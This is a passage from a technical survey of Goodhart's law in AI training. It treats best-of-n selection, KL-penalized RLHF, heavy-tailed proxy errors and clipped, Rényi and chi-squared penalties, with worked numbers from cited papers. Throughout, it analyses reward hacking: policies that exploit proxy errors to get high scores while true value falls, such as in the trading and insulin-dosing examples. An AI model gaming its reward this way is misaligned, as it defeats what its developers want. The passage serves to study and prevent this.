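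El-Mhamdi and Hoang suggest, more speculatively, that errors in practice may be largest where the true value is lowest. A proxy's score is often bounded even though the harm it fails to measure is not. Suppose reviewers give recommendation algorithms up to five stars, and one five-star algorithm has a true value of −1,000,000. Its error is then 1,000,005. If V has a heavy lower tail that the ratings miss, then X has a heavy upper tail and cannot be independent of V.

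Choosing a five-star algorithm makes such a disaster more likely than choosing at random only if harmful algorithms get five stars more often than the others. They would if whatever makes them harmful also helps them get five stars, as addictive recommendations might.

### Jointly normal variables

Majka and El-Mhamdi study dependence in two particular models. In the first, V and X are jointly normal with mean zero, variances a and b, and covariance c. For a high threshold t,

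E[V | U ≥ t] ≈ (a + c)/(a + b + 2c) · t.

The numerator is the covariance of U and V, and the denominator is the variance of U. When c = 0, this is the formula for independent normal variables.

The average of V falls as t rises if c is below −a, which means that U and V are negatively correlated. This can only happen if the error varies more than the goal does. Because X = U − V, its variance is

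b = Var(U) + a − 2 Cov(U, V),

and this is greater than a whenever Cov(U, V) is negative. Majka and El-Mhamdi assume that a is greater than b, so their result excludes this case.

For example, let a = 1, b = 9 and c = −2. V then falls by one sixth of a unit for each unit that the threshold rises. But the correlation between U and V under the base distribution is already −0.41, so anyone who could measure V on ordinary outcomes would see that higher proxy scores went with lower V. When the variables are jointly normal, the average of V is a linear function of the score, so it never rises and then falls.

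The effect of the covariance depends on how you measure optimization pressure. Majka and El-Mhamdi find that a negative covariance raises the average of V among outcomes where U exceeds a given threshold. But it also narrows the spread of U, so fewer outcomes reach that threshold. The table uses a = 1 and b = 0.25.

| Covariance c | Rise in V per unit of threshold | Average V in the top 1% |
|---|---|---|
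| −0.2 | 0.94 | 2.31 |
| 0 | 0.80 | 2.38 |
| 0.2 | 0.73 | 2.49 |

If a university admits a fixed share of applicants, a positive covariance between knowledge and scoring error is better, because strong applicants then tend to score even higher than their knowledge warrants, which helps separate them from the rest.

The correlation between U and V among the selected outcomes goes to zero whatever the covariance. For a high threshold it is approximately

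(a + c)√(a + b + 2c) / (t√(ab − c²)).

Bringing c² close to ab can postpone the decline as far as you like, because V and X then become nearly proportional and U measures V almost perfectly.

Majka and El-Mhamdi conclude that when the goal V and the error X are both light-tailed, dependence between them does not change the nature of Goodhart's law. Their proof covers only jointly normal variables with a greater than b. In the banded examples, V and X are also light-tailed, but V stays bounded and can end up below the baseline.

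### A power-law error that is largest for bad outcomes

In their second model, V is exponential with rate 1, so its baseline is 1 and its lowest possible value is 0. For an outcome with V = v, the chance that the error exceeds x is

exp(−v((x/η)^(β−1) − 1)) for x ≥ η.

Errors are therefore much larger when V is low, as they would be if the students who knew least cheated most. Over all outcomes, the error has a power-law tail and exceeds x with probability (η/x)^(β−1).

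For a high threshold, multiplying the density of V by the chance of passing gives each v a weight of about exp(−v(t/η)^(β−1)). V is then approximately exponential among the selected outcomes, with an average of

E[V | U ≥ t] ≈ (η/t)^(β−1).

This goes to 0. An independent error with the same power-law tail would only return V to its baseline of 1.

Majka and El-Mhamdi point out that, surprisingly, a larger β makes V fall faster even though it means a lighter tail. With η = 1 and a threshold of 100, V averages about 0.0001 if β = 3 and 0.000001 if β = 4. When the tail is lighter, a huge error is stronger evidence that V is very low.

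However, the share of outcomes that pass is also about (η/t)^(β−1). At a threshold of 100, one hundredth as many outcomes pass with β = 4 as with β = 3. If you keep the top one in a million, the threshold is 100 with β = 4 and 1,000 with β = 3, and V averages about one millionth in both cases. The weight of the tail affects how fast V falls as the required score rises, but it makes almost no difference to V when the share of outcomes kept is fixed.

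The fall to 0 also depends on how the model links V and X. If the largest errors belonged to the best outcomes instead, selection could raise V even if the errors followed the same overall power law.

### Four classes of Goodhart's law

Majka and El-Mhamdi sort these results into four classes by what happens to V and its correlation with U as the threshold rises.

| Class | Definition | Example |
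|---|---|---|
| None | The correlation stays positive and V approaches its maximum | Independent power laws, with the heavier tail on the goal |
| Benign | The correlation goes to zero but V approaches its maximum | Independent normal variables |
| Weak | The average of V stays below some level short of its maximum | A bounded goal with an independent exponential error |
| Strong | V approaches its minimum | The power-law error that is largest for bad outcomes |

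The paper's definitions of the classes overlap. With independent normal variables, the correlation is positive at every threshold but tends to zero, so this example meets the definitions of both "none" and "benign". Every strong case also counts as weak, since an average near the minimum is below the maximum.

In their 2024 paper, El-Mhamdi and Hoang instead define "strong" by a negative correlation among the top-scoring outcomes. When the goal is bounded and an independent error has a power-law tail, this correlation is negative but V returns to its baseline, so the case is strong by the 2024 definition and weak by the 2025 one. The 2024 paper uses a separate term, "infinite", for cases such as Theorem 6, where V goes to minus infinity.

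The proxy with noise between −2 and −1 is not strong under either definition. V converges to −1, although V has no lower bound, and its correlation with U among the selected outcomes is slightly positive at high thresholds. Heavy selection on this proxy is still worse than a random choice, but neither definition depends on how V compares with its baseline.

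## Proofs about picking the best of n samples

The limit theorems describe unlimited optimization pressure, but best-of-n with 16 samples applies a fixed, fairly modest amount. A single curve determines the expected value of V for every n.

### The winner's proxy quantile

An output's proxy quantile u is the share of the untuned model's output distribution that scores lower on the proxy. If no two outputs tie, the quantile of a random output is uniform between 0 and 1. The best of n samples has a quantile below u only if all n samples do, which has probability uⁿ. The best sample's quantile therefore has density n·uⁿ⁻¹, the Beta(n, 1) distribution, and its average is n/(n + 1).

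Let q(u) be the average V of the outputs at quantile u. Then

E[V] under best-of-n = ∫ q(u) · n·uⁿ⁻¹ du, from u = 0 to 1.

Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026) point out in *Whether or Where?* that only the ranking of the scores matters, so any rescaling that keeps the order changes nothing. The tail conditions in the limit theorems matter only through the shape of q near u = 1. The weight shifts quickly toward u = 1 as n grows, and at n = 64, 47% of winners come from the top 1% of outputs.

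### The KL cost

The same density gives the KL divergence from the base distribution. Its logarithm is ln n + (n − 1) ln u, and ln u averages −1/n for the winner, so

KL = ln n − (n − 1)/n.

Picking the best of 100 costs 3.6 nats, about one nat less than keeping only the top 1%.

The formula is exact when proxy scores have a continuous distribution, so that the same output never appears twice in a sample. Language models can produce the same output more than once, and Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) prove in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that for them the formula is only an upper bound. Earlier papers had used it as an equality. If a model has two possible answers, each with probability one half, the true divergence never exceeds ln 2, or 0.69 nats, but the formula gives 2.9 nats at n = 50 and grows without limit as n increases.

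Beirami and colleagues also show that if no output has a probability above δ, the formula is too high by at most 2n(n − 1)δ. If δ is one in a million and n is 100, the error is at most 0.02 nats. The formula is therefore accurate for long answers, but for one-word answers it can greatly overstate how far selection has moved the model. Mroueh (2024), in *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models*, proves the same bound in a different way.

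### A proxy that fails at the top

Suppose a reward model ranks most answers correctly but gives its highest scores to worthless answers with invented citations. Let q(u) = u up to u = 0.95, and let q(u) = 0 above it. Expected V is then

∫ u · n·uⁿ⁻¹ du, from 0 to 0.95 = n/(n + 1) · 0.95ⁿ⁺¹.

| n | KL cost in nats | Average proxy quantile | Winner in the top 5% | Expected V |
|---|---|---|---|---|
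| 1 | 0 | 0.50 | 5% | 0.45 |
| 2 | 0.19 | 0.67 | 10% | 0.57 |
| 4 | 0.64 | 0.80 | 19% | 0.62 |
| 14 | 1.71 | 0.93 | 51% | 0.43 |
| 50 | 2.93 | 0.98 | 92% | 0.07 |

V peaks at n = 4 and is below the baseline from n = 14 on. If V equals q(u) exactly for each answer, the proxy still scores the better of two random answers higher 90% of the time.

Going from n to n + 1 samples multiplies expected V by 0.95 · (1 + 1/(n(n + 2))), so expected V rises only while n(n + 2) is below 19. If the worthless share at the top is δ instead of 5%, expected V peaks near n = 1/√δ. That is about 10 samples when 1% of outputs are worthless and about 100 when one in 10,000 are.

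Gui and colleagues prove that a change confined to the top share δ of outputs can move expected V by at most a fraction 1 − (1 − δ)ⁿ of V's range, which is roughly nδ for small n. They conclude that such a fault has no visible effect until n is about 1/δ. In this example V starts to fall much earlier, because the gain from an extra sample is only about 1/n², so even a small loss cancels it.

### When V has a single peak

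Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, state a theorem about any selection method with one parameter for its pressure. It has three conditions:

- For any two settings of the parameter, the density of u under the higher setting, divided by the density under the lower one, strictly increases with u.
- The derivative of the log density with respect to the parameter is continuous and strictly increasing in u.
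- V is bounded and non-negative.

Under the theorem, expected V either is monotonic or has exactly one turning point. Best-of-n meets the first two conditions. The ratio of the densities for m and n samples is (m/n)·uᵐ⁻ⁿ, which increases with u when m is larger than n, and the derivative of the log density with respect to n is 1/n + ln u.

The theorem is too strong as stated. If V is 1 for outputs between quantiles 0.3 and 0.4 and between 0.99 and 0.995, and 0 for all others, expected V starts at 0.105, falls to 0.03 at n = 5, rises to 0.25 near n = 139 and then falls toward 0. The proof uses a result about averaging a fixed function under a changing distribution, but applies it to a function that changes with n.

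A theorem by Gui and colleagues supplies the missing condition: if q has a single peak, then so does expected V as a function of n. More generally, expected V never has more turning points than q. One more sample changes expected V by

∫ uⁿ(1 − u) dq(u).

Suppose q rises up to u\* and falls after it. Dividing the integral by (u\*)ⁿ keeps its sign and leaves the factor (u/u\*)ⁿ. As n grows, this factor shrinks where q is rising and grows where q is falling, so once an extra sample lowers V, every later one does too. The worked example meets this condition, so its peak at n = 4 is the only one.

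Going from one sample to two changes expected V by twice the covariance between V and u, so the second sample raises expected V exactly when V and u are positively correlated. For answers that are simply right or wrong, *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada, 2026) gives an equivalent condition, which is that a random correct answer outscores a random incorrect one more than half the time.

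What happens at large n depends on which group has the heavier upper tail. Yano and colleagues work through the case where both groups have normal scores, correct answers have the higher mean and incorrect answers have the larger spread. Accuracy then rises at first and eventually falls. The highest incorrect score typically catches up with the highest correct one at about

n = exp((difference in means)² / (2 · (difference in standard deviations)²)).

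When the means are one unit apart, the formula gives about 7 samples if the standard deviations differ by 0.5, and about 3,000 if they differ by 0.25. It doesn't account for how common correct answers are or give the exact peak. But it shows that a small difference in spread, which pairwise accuracy would hardly reveal, can greatly change the safe number of samples.

### Finding the peak with HedgeTune

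HedgeTune, the method that Khalaf and colleagues propose, looks for the n at which the derivative of expected V is zero:

∫ q(u) · (1 + n ln u) · uⁿ⁻¹ du = 0.

HedgeTune needs a set of outputs from the base model, each with a proxy score and a true score, but not the model's weights or output probabilities. It converts the proxy scores to quantiles, replaces the integral with a sum over the outputs, solves for n with a standard root-finding method and rounds to the nearest whole number. In the worked example the root is 3.94, which rounds to n = 4.

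The true scores are hard to obtain. Khalaf and colleagues suggest getting them once, for calibration, from a language model judge or from a reward model too expensive for everyday use. Like any gold standard, either source may share some of the proxy's mistakes.

The set also has to include enough of the highest-scoring outputs. A developer who labels 20 random answers has a 36% chance of getting none from the top 5%, and the proxy would then appear to work perfectly. Gui and colleagues therefore warn against extrapolating a rising curve to n larger than the size of the pool. If q has several peaks, a root may not be the best n. In the example with two bands of good outputs, the root near n = 5 is a minimum. Computing expected V for every n of interest from the same labelled outputs avoids that mistake.

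### Bounds on the loss from best-of-n

A developer who knows how large the proxy's errors are on average, but not which outputs have them, can still bound the harm. Let V and U be scaled to lie between 0 and 1, and let ε² be the average of X² under the base distribution. Best-of-n makes no output more than n times as likely as it was under the base distribution, so the selected output's average squared error is at most nε², and its average error is at most √n·ε. In the worked example, ε is 0.22, so the bound on the average error at n = 4 is 0.44, while the actual average error is 0.18.

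Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, combine this with the benefit of more samples. They bound the regret, which is how far expected V falls short of what a better policy would achieve. For large enough n, and up to a constant factor, the regret is at most

C · ln(1/ε)/n + √n · ε.

C measures coverage and is large if the better policy relies on answers the base model rarely writes. As n grows, the sample is more likely to contain a good answer, which lowers the first term, and more likely to contain a badly overrated one, which raises the second.

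With the best choice of n, the bound shrinks like ε^(2/3), ignoring logarithms. Huang and colleagues prove that best-of-n cannot guarantee anything better at this level of coverage. They also construct cases in which the regret grows like √n·ε. These are worst cases, but with independent normal errors V keeps rising with n.

Inference-time pessimism, an alternative to best-of-n, weights each output in proportion to how far its score exceeds a cutoff. A separate parameter limits how much more likely any output can become, so the guarantee doesn't get worse as n grows. Its regret bound shrinks in proportion to the proxy's error ε, so making the error 1,000 times smaller improves the guarantee by a factor of 1,000, compared with 100 for best-of-n.

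Whether best-of-n is optimal depends on how success is measured. *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (2026) finds that it is optimal, with a well-chosen n, if the goal is to win as many comparisons as possible rather than to achieve a high average V. Too large an n still lowers performance.

### Soft best-of-n

Soft best-of-n draws n samples and picks one at random, with probability proportional to exp(U/β). A very small β gives ordinary best-of-n, and a very large β gives a uniformly random pick. *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (Verdun, Oesterling and colleagues, 2025) shows that as n grows with β fixed, the output distribution approaches the base distribution reweighted by exp(U/β), and the KL divergence between the two shrinks like 1/n.

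This limits the damage from drawing too many samples. If U is the proxy quantile in the worked example, then β = 0.22 with unlimited samples gives an expected V of 0.59, slightly below the 0.62 from best-of-4 but far above the 0.07 from best-of-50. A β of 0.05 lowers it to 0.33, which is below the baseline, so the benefit still depends on choosing β well.

Aminian, Shenfeld and colleagues (2025), in *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens*, prove that the KL cost is at most ln(n / (1 + (n − 1)·exp(−1/β))), which never exceeds 1/β however large n is. They also bound the regret relative to the highest possible V by the sum of three terms:

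| Term | Source of the loss | How to reduce it |
|---|---|---|
| √ε(β) · (√C_U + √C_V) | Errors in the proxy | Larger β |
| 2 · √(½ · ln(1 + (C_U − 1)/n)) | Too few samples | Larger n |
| β · ln C_V | Picking outputs with lower scores | Smaller β |

C_U is 1 divided by the base probability of getting a top-scoring output, and C_V is the same for outputs with the highest V. The error measure ε(β) is β · ln E[exp(X²/β)]. It is close to the average squared error when β is large and to the largest squared error when β is small. Lowering β gains more from the proxy but increases the bound's penalty for the proxy's worst errors, and the bound is often lowest at an intermediate β.

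A smaller bound for the soft version doesn't prove that it performs better than ordinary best-of-n. Suppose a quarter of outputs have both the top score and the highest V, while one output in 10,000 has an error of 0.5 but still scores below the top. With unlimited samples, the bound for the soft version is about 0.16 at β = 0.07. The bound for ordinary best-of-n is 2, which is uninformative because V lies between 0 and 1. But ordinary best-of-n would always pick an output with the highest V here, because the overrated outputs never have the top score.

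The bound is also useless when the top score is very rare. In the worked example, the chance of drawing the highest score is zero, so C_U is infinite. The bound is more informative for coarse scores that many outputs share, such as five-star ratings.

### Errors among the highest-scoring outputs

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Chasing the Tail*, study where a proxy's errors do the most damage. They consider policies that maximize U minus β times the KL divergence, and assume that the proxy gives the outputs the same set of scores as V but in a different order. With scores uniform between 0 and 1, the expected true objective is

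E[V] = ∫ q(u) · exp(u/β) du / ∫ exp(u/β) du.

At a given β, the KL divergence is the same for every reordering, so all such proxies apply the same optimization pressure. The weight on errors grows exponentially with u, so errors at high u matter most. With β = 0.1, an error at quantile 0.99 is weighted 134 times as heavily as an equally large one at the median.

Best-of-n instead has the weight n·uⁿ⁻¹, which also increases with u. We test the idea by changing the fault in the worked example. In each row of the table, q(u) = u outside the faulty 5%.

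| Fault in the proxy | Expected V, n = 4 | Expected V, n = 50 | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.80 | 0.98 | 1 |
| Middle 5% are worthless | 0.79 | 0.98 | 1 |
| Top 5% are in reverse order | 0.80 | 0.96 | 0.95 |
| Top 5% are worthless | 0.62 | 0.07 | 0 |

The size of a proxy's ranking errors matters as well as their position. As Zhang and colleagues predict, worthless outputs in the middle of the ranking hardly matter, while the same number at the top ruins the result. But reversing the order of the top 5%, one of their own test cases, does very little harm, because every output there is still good.

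Zhang and colleagues conclude that a reward model mainly needs to tell excellent answers from great ones. The proxy in the worked example does this, since it ranks all the answers that have any value in the correct order, but it fails because it ranks worthless answers above all of them. The weight in the formula depends on the proxy score, not on V, so a developer also has to check which bad answers get top scores.

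## Proofs about policies held close to a starting model

Best-of-n leaves the model unchanged and selects among its outputs. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers instead train the chatbot to write answers that a reward model scores highly. The reward model learned from answers similar to the starting model's, so its scores become less reliable as the chatbot's answers become less similar to them. According to Kwa and colleagues, the main purpose of the KL penalty is to keep the chatbot's answers in the range where the reward model's errors are small.

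### The optimal policy

Let π₀ be the starting model. The developers want the policy π that maximizes E_π[U] − β · KL(π‖π₀). Consider the policy

π\*(y) = π₀(y) · exp(U(y)/β) / Z,

where Z is the average of exp(U/β) under the starting model. If Z is finite, substituting π\* into the definition of KL divergence gives

E_π[U] − β · KL(π‖π₀) = β ln Z − β · KL(π‖π\*).

Only the last term depends on π, and it is zero when π = π\* and negative otherwise. The optimal policy is therefore π\*, and the maximum is β ln Z. Soft best-of-n approaches the same policy as the number of samples grows.

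The formula is much older than language models. *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026) traces it to the Boltzmann distribution of statistical physics, where β corresponds to temperature. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) interprets π₀ as a prior and the reward as evidence that updates it. Real training only approximates π\*, so *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) calls the reweighting an idealized form of training.

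*How to post-train on a surrogate* (Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of the reweighting going wrong. Suppose one in 1,000 of the starting model's answers is bad, with V = −1 but a proxy score of 1. All other answers have V = 0 and a score of 0. The proxy looks accurate on the starting model's outputs, with an average squared error of 0.004. But the reweighting multiplies the odds of a bad answer by exp(1/β), so bad answers make up 0.3% of the output at β = 1, 13% at β = 0.2 and 96% at β = 0.1.

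### Large proxy gains at almost no KL cost

In this example, a strong enough penalty keeps bad answers rare. But Kwa and colleagues prove (Theorem 1) that when scores are heavy-tailed, the proxy can grow without limit however strong the penalty is.

To see why, ignore V for the moment, so that U = X, and suppose the error exceeds t with probability t⁻³ for every t above 1. Now construct a new distribution. Multiply the probability of every outcome above t by the same factor, so that together they have probability 10/t, and scale down the rest to compensate. Outcomes above t average 1.5t, so the mean of U rises by about 15 whatever t is. If q is the original probability of exceeding t and p is the new one, the cost is

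KL = p ln(p/q) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − q)).

The table compares this to an exponential error with rate 1.

| Threshold t | New chance of exceeding t | Power law: gain in U | Power law: KL in nats | Exponential: gain in U | Exponential: KL in nats |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10% | 14.8 | 1.06 | 10 | 9.7 |
| 10,000 | 0.1% | 15 | 0.02 | 10 | 10 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.001% | 15 | 0.0003 | 10 | 10 |

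The general proof replaces 10 with any constant c. The mean then rises by at least about c, and the KL divergence is at most about c · ln(1/q)/t. For a heavy-tailed distribution, ln(1/q) grows more slowly than t, so the KL divergence goes to zero as t grows. For the exponential distribution, ln(1/q) equals t, so the KL divergence stays near c. If p is instead t^(−0.8), the gain in the mean for the power law grows without bound, like t^0.2, while the KL divergence still goes to zero.

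Theorem 2 shows that light tails rule this out. Because KL(π‖π\*) is never negative, the formula for the maximum implies that for every policy and every β,

E_π[U] ≤ β ln Z + β · KL(π‖π₀).

If U is light-tailed, Z is finite for large enough β, so a limit on the KL divergence also limits the proxy. The largest possible gain goes to zero as the divergence does. For a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, the gain is at most σ√(2 · KL), so 0.02 nats can raise the mean by at most a fifth of a standard deviation. For the exponential distribution in the table, any policy needs at least 7.6 nats to gain 10.

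### From scores to language models

Theorem 1 is about distributions of numbers, while a language model chooses one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Theorem 3 connects the two in three steps:

1. Multiply the probability of every complete text that scores above t by one factor, and that of every other text by another. Texts with the same score keep their relative probabilities, so the KL divergence between the distributions of texts equals the divergence between the distributions of scores.
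2. Turn the new distribution of texts into a policy. After any partial text, the policy picks the next token as often as that token comes next among the new distribution's texts that begin the same way.
3. Add up the divergence token by token. The expected total equals the divergence between the distributions of texts, so it is just as small.

The second step works because adding a token to a text has only one possible result and the reward depends only on the finished text.

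By Corollary 1, if U is heavy-tailed under the starting model and V is light-tailed, there are policies whose KL divergence goes to zero and whose proxy score goes to infinity while V ends no higher than the baseline. At t = 10,000, a chatbot with such a policy answers like the starting model 99.9% of the time and otherwise writes a text with an enormous score. If V lies between 0 and 1, its average can change by at most about 0.001. The corollary holds even if the error depends on V. If V has a heavy lower tail and the overrated texts are disastrous, V can fall far below the baseline at the same tiny KL divergence.

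### Whether training would find these policies

These theorems prove that such policies exist. They also show that the penalized objective has no finite maximum for any β, because the proxy can grow without limit while the penalty stays near zero. Z is then infinite, so the formula for π\* does not define a policy.

They do not prove that training finds such a policy. Other policies also have unlimited scores, and Kwa and colleagues think it more likely that the proxy and the KL divergence would grow together, which could allow V to grow too. Reinforcement learning also trains on texts the model actually writes, and under the power law only one text in a trillion scores above 10,000. But one in a million scores above 100, so training might reach extreme scores gradually.

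Kwa and colleagues think failure is more likely when developers hold the KL divergence near a fixed target. They imagine a model that can adjust the quality of its answers, how often it writes overrated texts, and how overrated those texts are. Suppose the target is one nat. If V is standard normal, using the whole nat to improve quality raises V by 1.4. Using it to produce more texts that score above 10,000 makes them about 4% of the output and raises the proxy by about 640. An optimizer given only the proxy would therefore use almost none of the divergence to improve quality.

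### The favourable case

According to Theorem 4, if V and X are light-tailed and V has no upper limit, then V grows without limit under the optimal policy as β goes to zero. The theorem's statement doesn't include the assumption that V and X are independent, but Kwa and colleagues say elsewhere in the paper that it is needed.

Independence makes the result easy to see. Write λ = 1/β. Because exp(λU) = exp(λV) · exp(λX), the reweighting acts on V and X separately, and V has a new density proportional to

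f(v) · exp(λv),

which does not depend on the error. As λ grows, V rises toward its upper limit, provided that exp(λU) has a finite mean for every λ.

If V and the error X are normal with variances a and b, the optimal policy has an average V of a/β and a KL divergence of (a + b)/(2β²). The error does not change the average V at a given β, but reaching the same average V requires more divergence. With a = 1 and b = 0.25, the optimal policy at a divergence of 4.6 nats has an average V of 2.71. Keeping only the top 1% by proxy score gives an average V of 2.38 at the same divergence.

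Light tails alone do not guarantee the finite mean. Let V be exponential with rate 2 and the error X exponential with rate 1. The reweighting lowers the rates to 2 − λ and 1 − λ, so as β falls toward 1, the average of V rises from 0.5 toward 1 while the average of X goes to infinity. For β of 1 or less, the objective has no finite maximum, so no optimal policy exists and the theorem does not apply. The average of V therefore approaches a limit of 1, the same limit as under threshold selection.

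Dependence is a bigger problem. Take the earlier example in which V is standard normal and the proxy is exact except when V lies between −2 and −1, where it has normal noise with variance 4. All tails are light and exp(λU) always has a finite mean, but the optimal policy's average V rises and then falls as β shrinks:

| β | Average V under the optimal policy |
|---|---|
| 2 | 0.43 |
| 1 | 0.72 |
| 1/2 | −0.60 |
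| 1/3 | −1.21 |
| Limit as β goes to 0 | −1 |

Because real errors probably depend on V, Kwa and colleagues conclude that the KL penalty alone cannot explain why RLHF has worked as well as it has.

### Bounded and clipped rewards

If scores have an upper limit, catastrophic Goodhart cannot occur, because the proxy cannot grow without limit. If scores span a range of width R, no policy can raise the average score by more than R√(KL/2). Overoptimization can still occur, as in the example with one bad answer in 1,000, where every score is 0 or 1 but the policy gives mostly bad answers when β is small.

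Limiting the reward can also remove important information. Kwa and colleagues give the example of a stock-trading agent, whose profits are naturally heavy-tailed. Suppose its developers clip the daily reward to between −$1,000 and $1,000. A strategy that earns $1,000 on 99 days and loses $1,000,000 on the hundredth then gets an average reward of $980 a day, although it really loses $9,010 a day. Clipping only the gains would prevent unlimited rewards and still count losses in full, but the reward would not reflect the size of rare large profits. For Atari games, by contrast, researchers routinely clip changes in score to between −1 and 1.

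How developers impose the limit matters. Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, subtract the score of a reference answer and pass the difference through a sigmoid, an S-shaped function that here runs from 0 to 1. The result is the reward model's estimate of the probability that a person would prefer the new answer to the reference. They trained a small model, Gemma2-2B, with several versions of the reward and had another language model compare its answers with the starting model's:

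| Reward used in training | Win rate against the starting model, adjusted for length |
|---|---|
| Unchanged | 0.1% |
| Clipped to within one standard deviation of the running mean | 0.0% |
| Rescaled between the running minimum and maximum | 67.0% |
| Sigmoid of the difference from a reference answer | 70.8% |

The limits in the second row moved with the running mean, so they set no fixed ceiling. In a separate comparison, lower fixed ceilings reduced the damage. The sigmoid also has to apply to each answer's score. Kwa and colleagues point out that if developers apply it to the average score instead, a policy with a few enormous scores can get almost the maximum reward with almost no KL divergence from the starting model, while V stays near the baseline.

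Dandapanthula and colleagues keep the KL penalty and correct the proxy with human labels before training. Suppose the bad answers, still one in 1,000 overall, consist of 100 equally likely texts. Labelling 71,000 random outputs of the starting model would miss about half of them, and strong optimization would find the ones it missed. They instead label outputs that become likely under some reward close to the proxy. By their theorem, about 1,500 labels would be enough to find all 100 texts with 95% probability. The method assumes that the true reward is close to the proxy, which they say nobody can usually verify.

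### Rényi penalties

Another remedy is to charge more for making rare outputs common. The Rényi divergence of order k, for k above 1, is

D_k(π‖π₀) = ln(E₀[(π/π₀)ᵏ]) / (k − 1),

where E₀ is the average under the starting model. It approaches the KL divergence as k approaches 1. At order 2 it equals ln(1 + χ²), where the chi-squared divergence χ² is E₀[(π/π₀)²] − 1. For the power-law policies in the table, the order-2 divergence is 13.8 nats at t = 10,000 and 18.4 at t = 1,000,000. The cost now rises with t instead of vanishing.

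Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, derive the policy with the highest average score under a limit on this divergence. Unless the limit is loose enough for the policy to produce only top-scoring outputs, the policy drops every output whose score U is below a cutoff s and weights the others by (U − s)^(1/(k−1)). At order k = 2, the weight is proportional to U − s, as in inference-time pessimism. An output 100 points above the cutoff then gets 10 times the weight of one 10 points above it, compared with exp(90) times under a KL penalty with β = 1.

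They also prove that a limit on the Rényi divergence limits the proxy's average if the chance of a score beyond x falls at least as fast as exp(−xᶿ), up to scaling, for some positive θ. This covers many heavy-tailed distributions but not power laws. For power laws, Hölder's inequality gives a similar limit if the average of |U|^(k/(k−1)) is finite, where k is the order of the divergence. With a tail of t⁻³, this requires an order above 1.5. At order 1.2, a limit on the divergence no longer limits the proxy's average. The divergence of the policies in the table falls from 0.30 at t = 10,000 to 0.02 at t = 1,000,000.

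These results limit how far the proxy can rise but don't guarantee that V rises with it. A policy that gives only the bad answers from the one-in-1,000 example has a divergence from the starting model of ln 1,000, about 6.9 nats, at every order.

### Chi-squared penalties and correlation

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, prove a guarantee about V itself. Let ρ be the correlation between U and V under the starting policy, and let g be the rise in the average proxy score, in standard deviations of U. Then

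(rise in V) / (standard deviation of V) ≥ (g − √((1 − ρ²) · χ²)) / ρ.

The proof shifts and scales U and V so that both have mean zero and variance one under the starting policy. The difference U − ρV then has mean zero and variance 1 − ρ². By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, moving to a new policy can raise the average of this difference by at most √((1 − ρ²) · χ²). Any further rise in the average of U must come from the ρV term.

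The guarantee doesn't assume independence and requires only that both variances be finite. It suggests maximizing U minus a multiple of √χ², with a smaller multiple when the correlation is higher. In the best-of-n example where the top 5% of outputs are worthless, ρ is 0.73. The bound guarantees improvement for up to 9 samples, and V actually stays above the baseline for up to 13. But developers have to estimate ρ from labelled outputs, and a small sample can miss rare outputs that are very bad.

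Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, call this guarantee weak and calculate the worst case over all true objectives that have correlation ρ with the proxy:

ρg − √(1 − ρ²) · √(χ² − g²).

This estimates the possible loss more accurately. For 50 samples in the same example, V falls by 1.3 standard deviations, while the first bound allows a fall of 2.4 and the second a fall of 2.0. But both bounds are positive under the same condition, g² > (1 − ρ²) · χ², so they guarantee an improvement for the same policies. Neither covers policies that do things the starting policy never does, where the true objective could be arbitrarily bad.

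Sometimes no policy meets the condition even though a better policy exists. Laidlaw and colleagues construct such a case for every correlation between 0 and 1. In their examples, part of the variation in scores comes from the starting situation, which the policy cannot control, just as a chatbot cannot control what its users ask.

Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, arrive at the chi-squared penalty by studying a different problem, a reward model trained on too little data. They prove that with this penalty, the amount of data needed to compete with a given policy depends on how well the data cover that policy, not on how well they cover the worst-covered policy. Their proof assumes that judges' choices reflect the true reward apart from random noise, so it does not apply when all the judges share a bias.

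### Penalties for agents that act over many steps

When an agent takes many actions, developers can compare it with the starting model by the choices each makes in a given situation or by the situations each ends up in. The second comparison uses the occupancy measure, the vector of discounted frequencies with which a policy takes each action in each state. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that penalizing the average difference in choices cannot guarantee an improvement in V when that difference is measured with any of a broad class of divergences, including KL and chi-squared.

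The proof uses an agent that can leave a good state but never return to it. Suppose the starting policy leaves with probability 0.001 at each step, and the discount factor is 0.999. A new policy that leaves with probability 0.002 differs by about 0.0004 nats per step. But among the runs this choice affects, the share of discounted time in the bad state rises from one half to about two thirds. If the proxy rewards the bad state, the penalized objective improves while V falls.

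Laidlaw and colleagues found the same pattern in a simulation of insulin dosing, where a policy that usually gave slightly less insulin than the starting policy drove glucose far outside the healthy range. The starting policy had a true reward of −72,600. The best KL penalty on choices lowered the true reward to −73,400, while the best chi-squared penalty on occupancy raised it to −47,600.

Switching to occupancy measures does not by itself solve the heavy-tail problem, because Kwa and colleagues' result also applies to the KL divergence between them. For a chatbot that gives a single answer to each question, comparing occupancy measures is equivalent to comparing action distributions, so only the choice of divergence matters. The two comparisons can differ when the model uses tools or converses over several turns.

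## Proofs about attributes the proxy leaves out

In the limit theorems, every outcome has a fixed error, and optimization changes only how often each outcome occurs. But an optimizer can also raise the proxy by taking time or money away from things the proxy leaves out. The true objective V can then fall even if the proxy has no random error or heavy tail. Economists studied this problem in workers long before AI researchers considered it in machines.

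### Workers paid for some of their tasks

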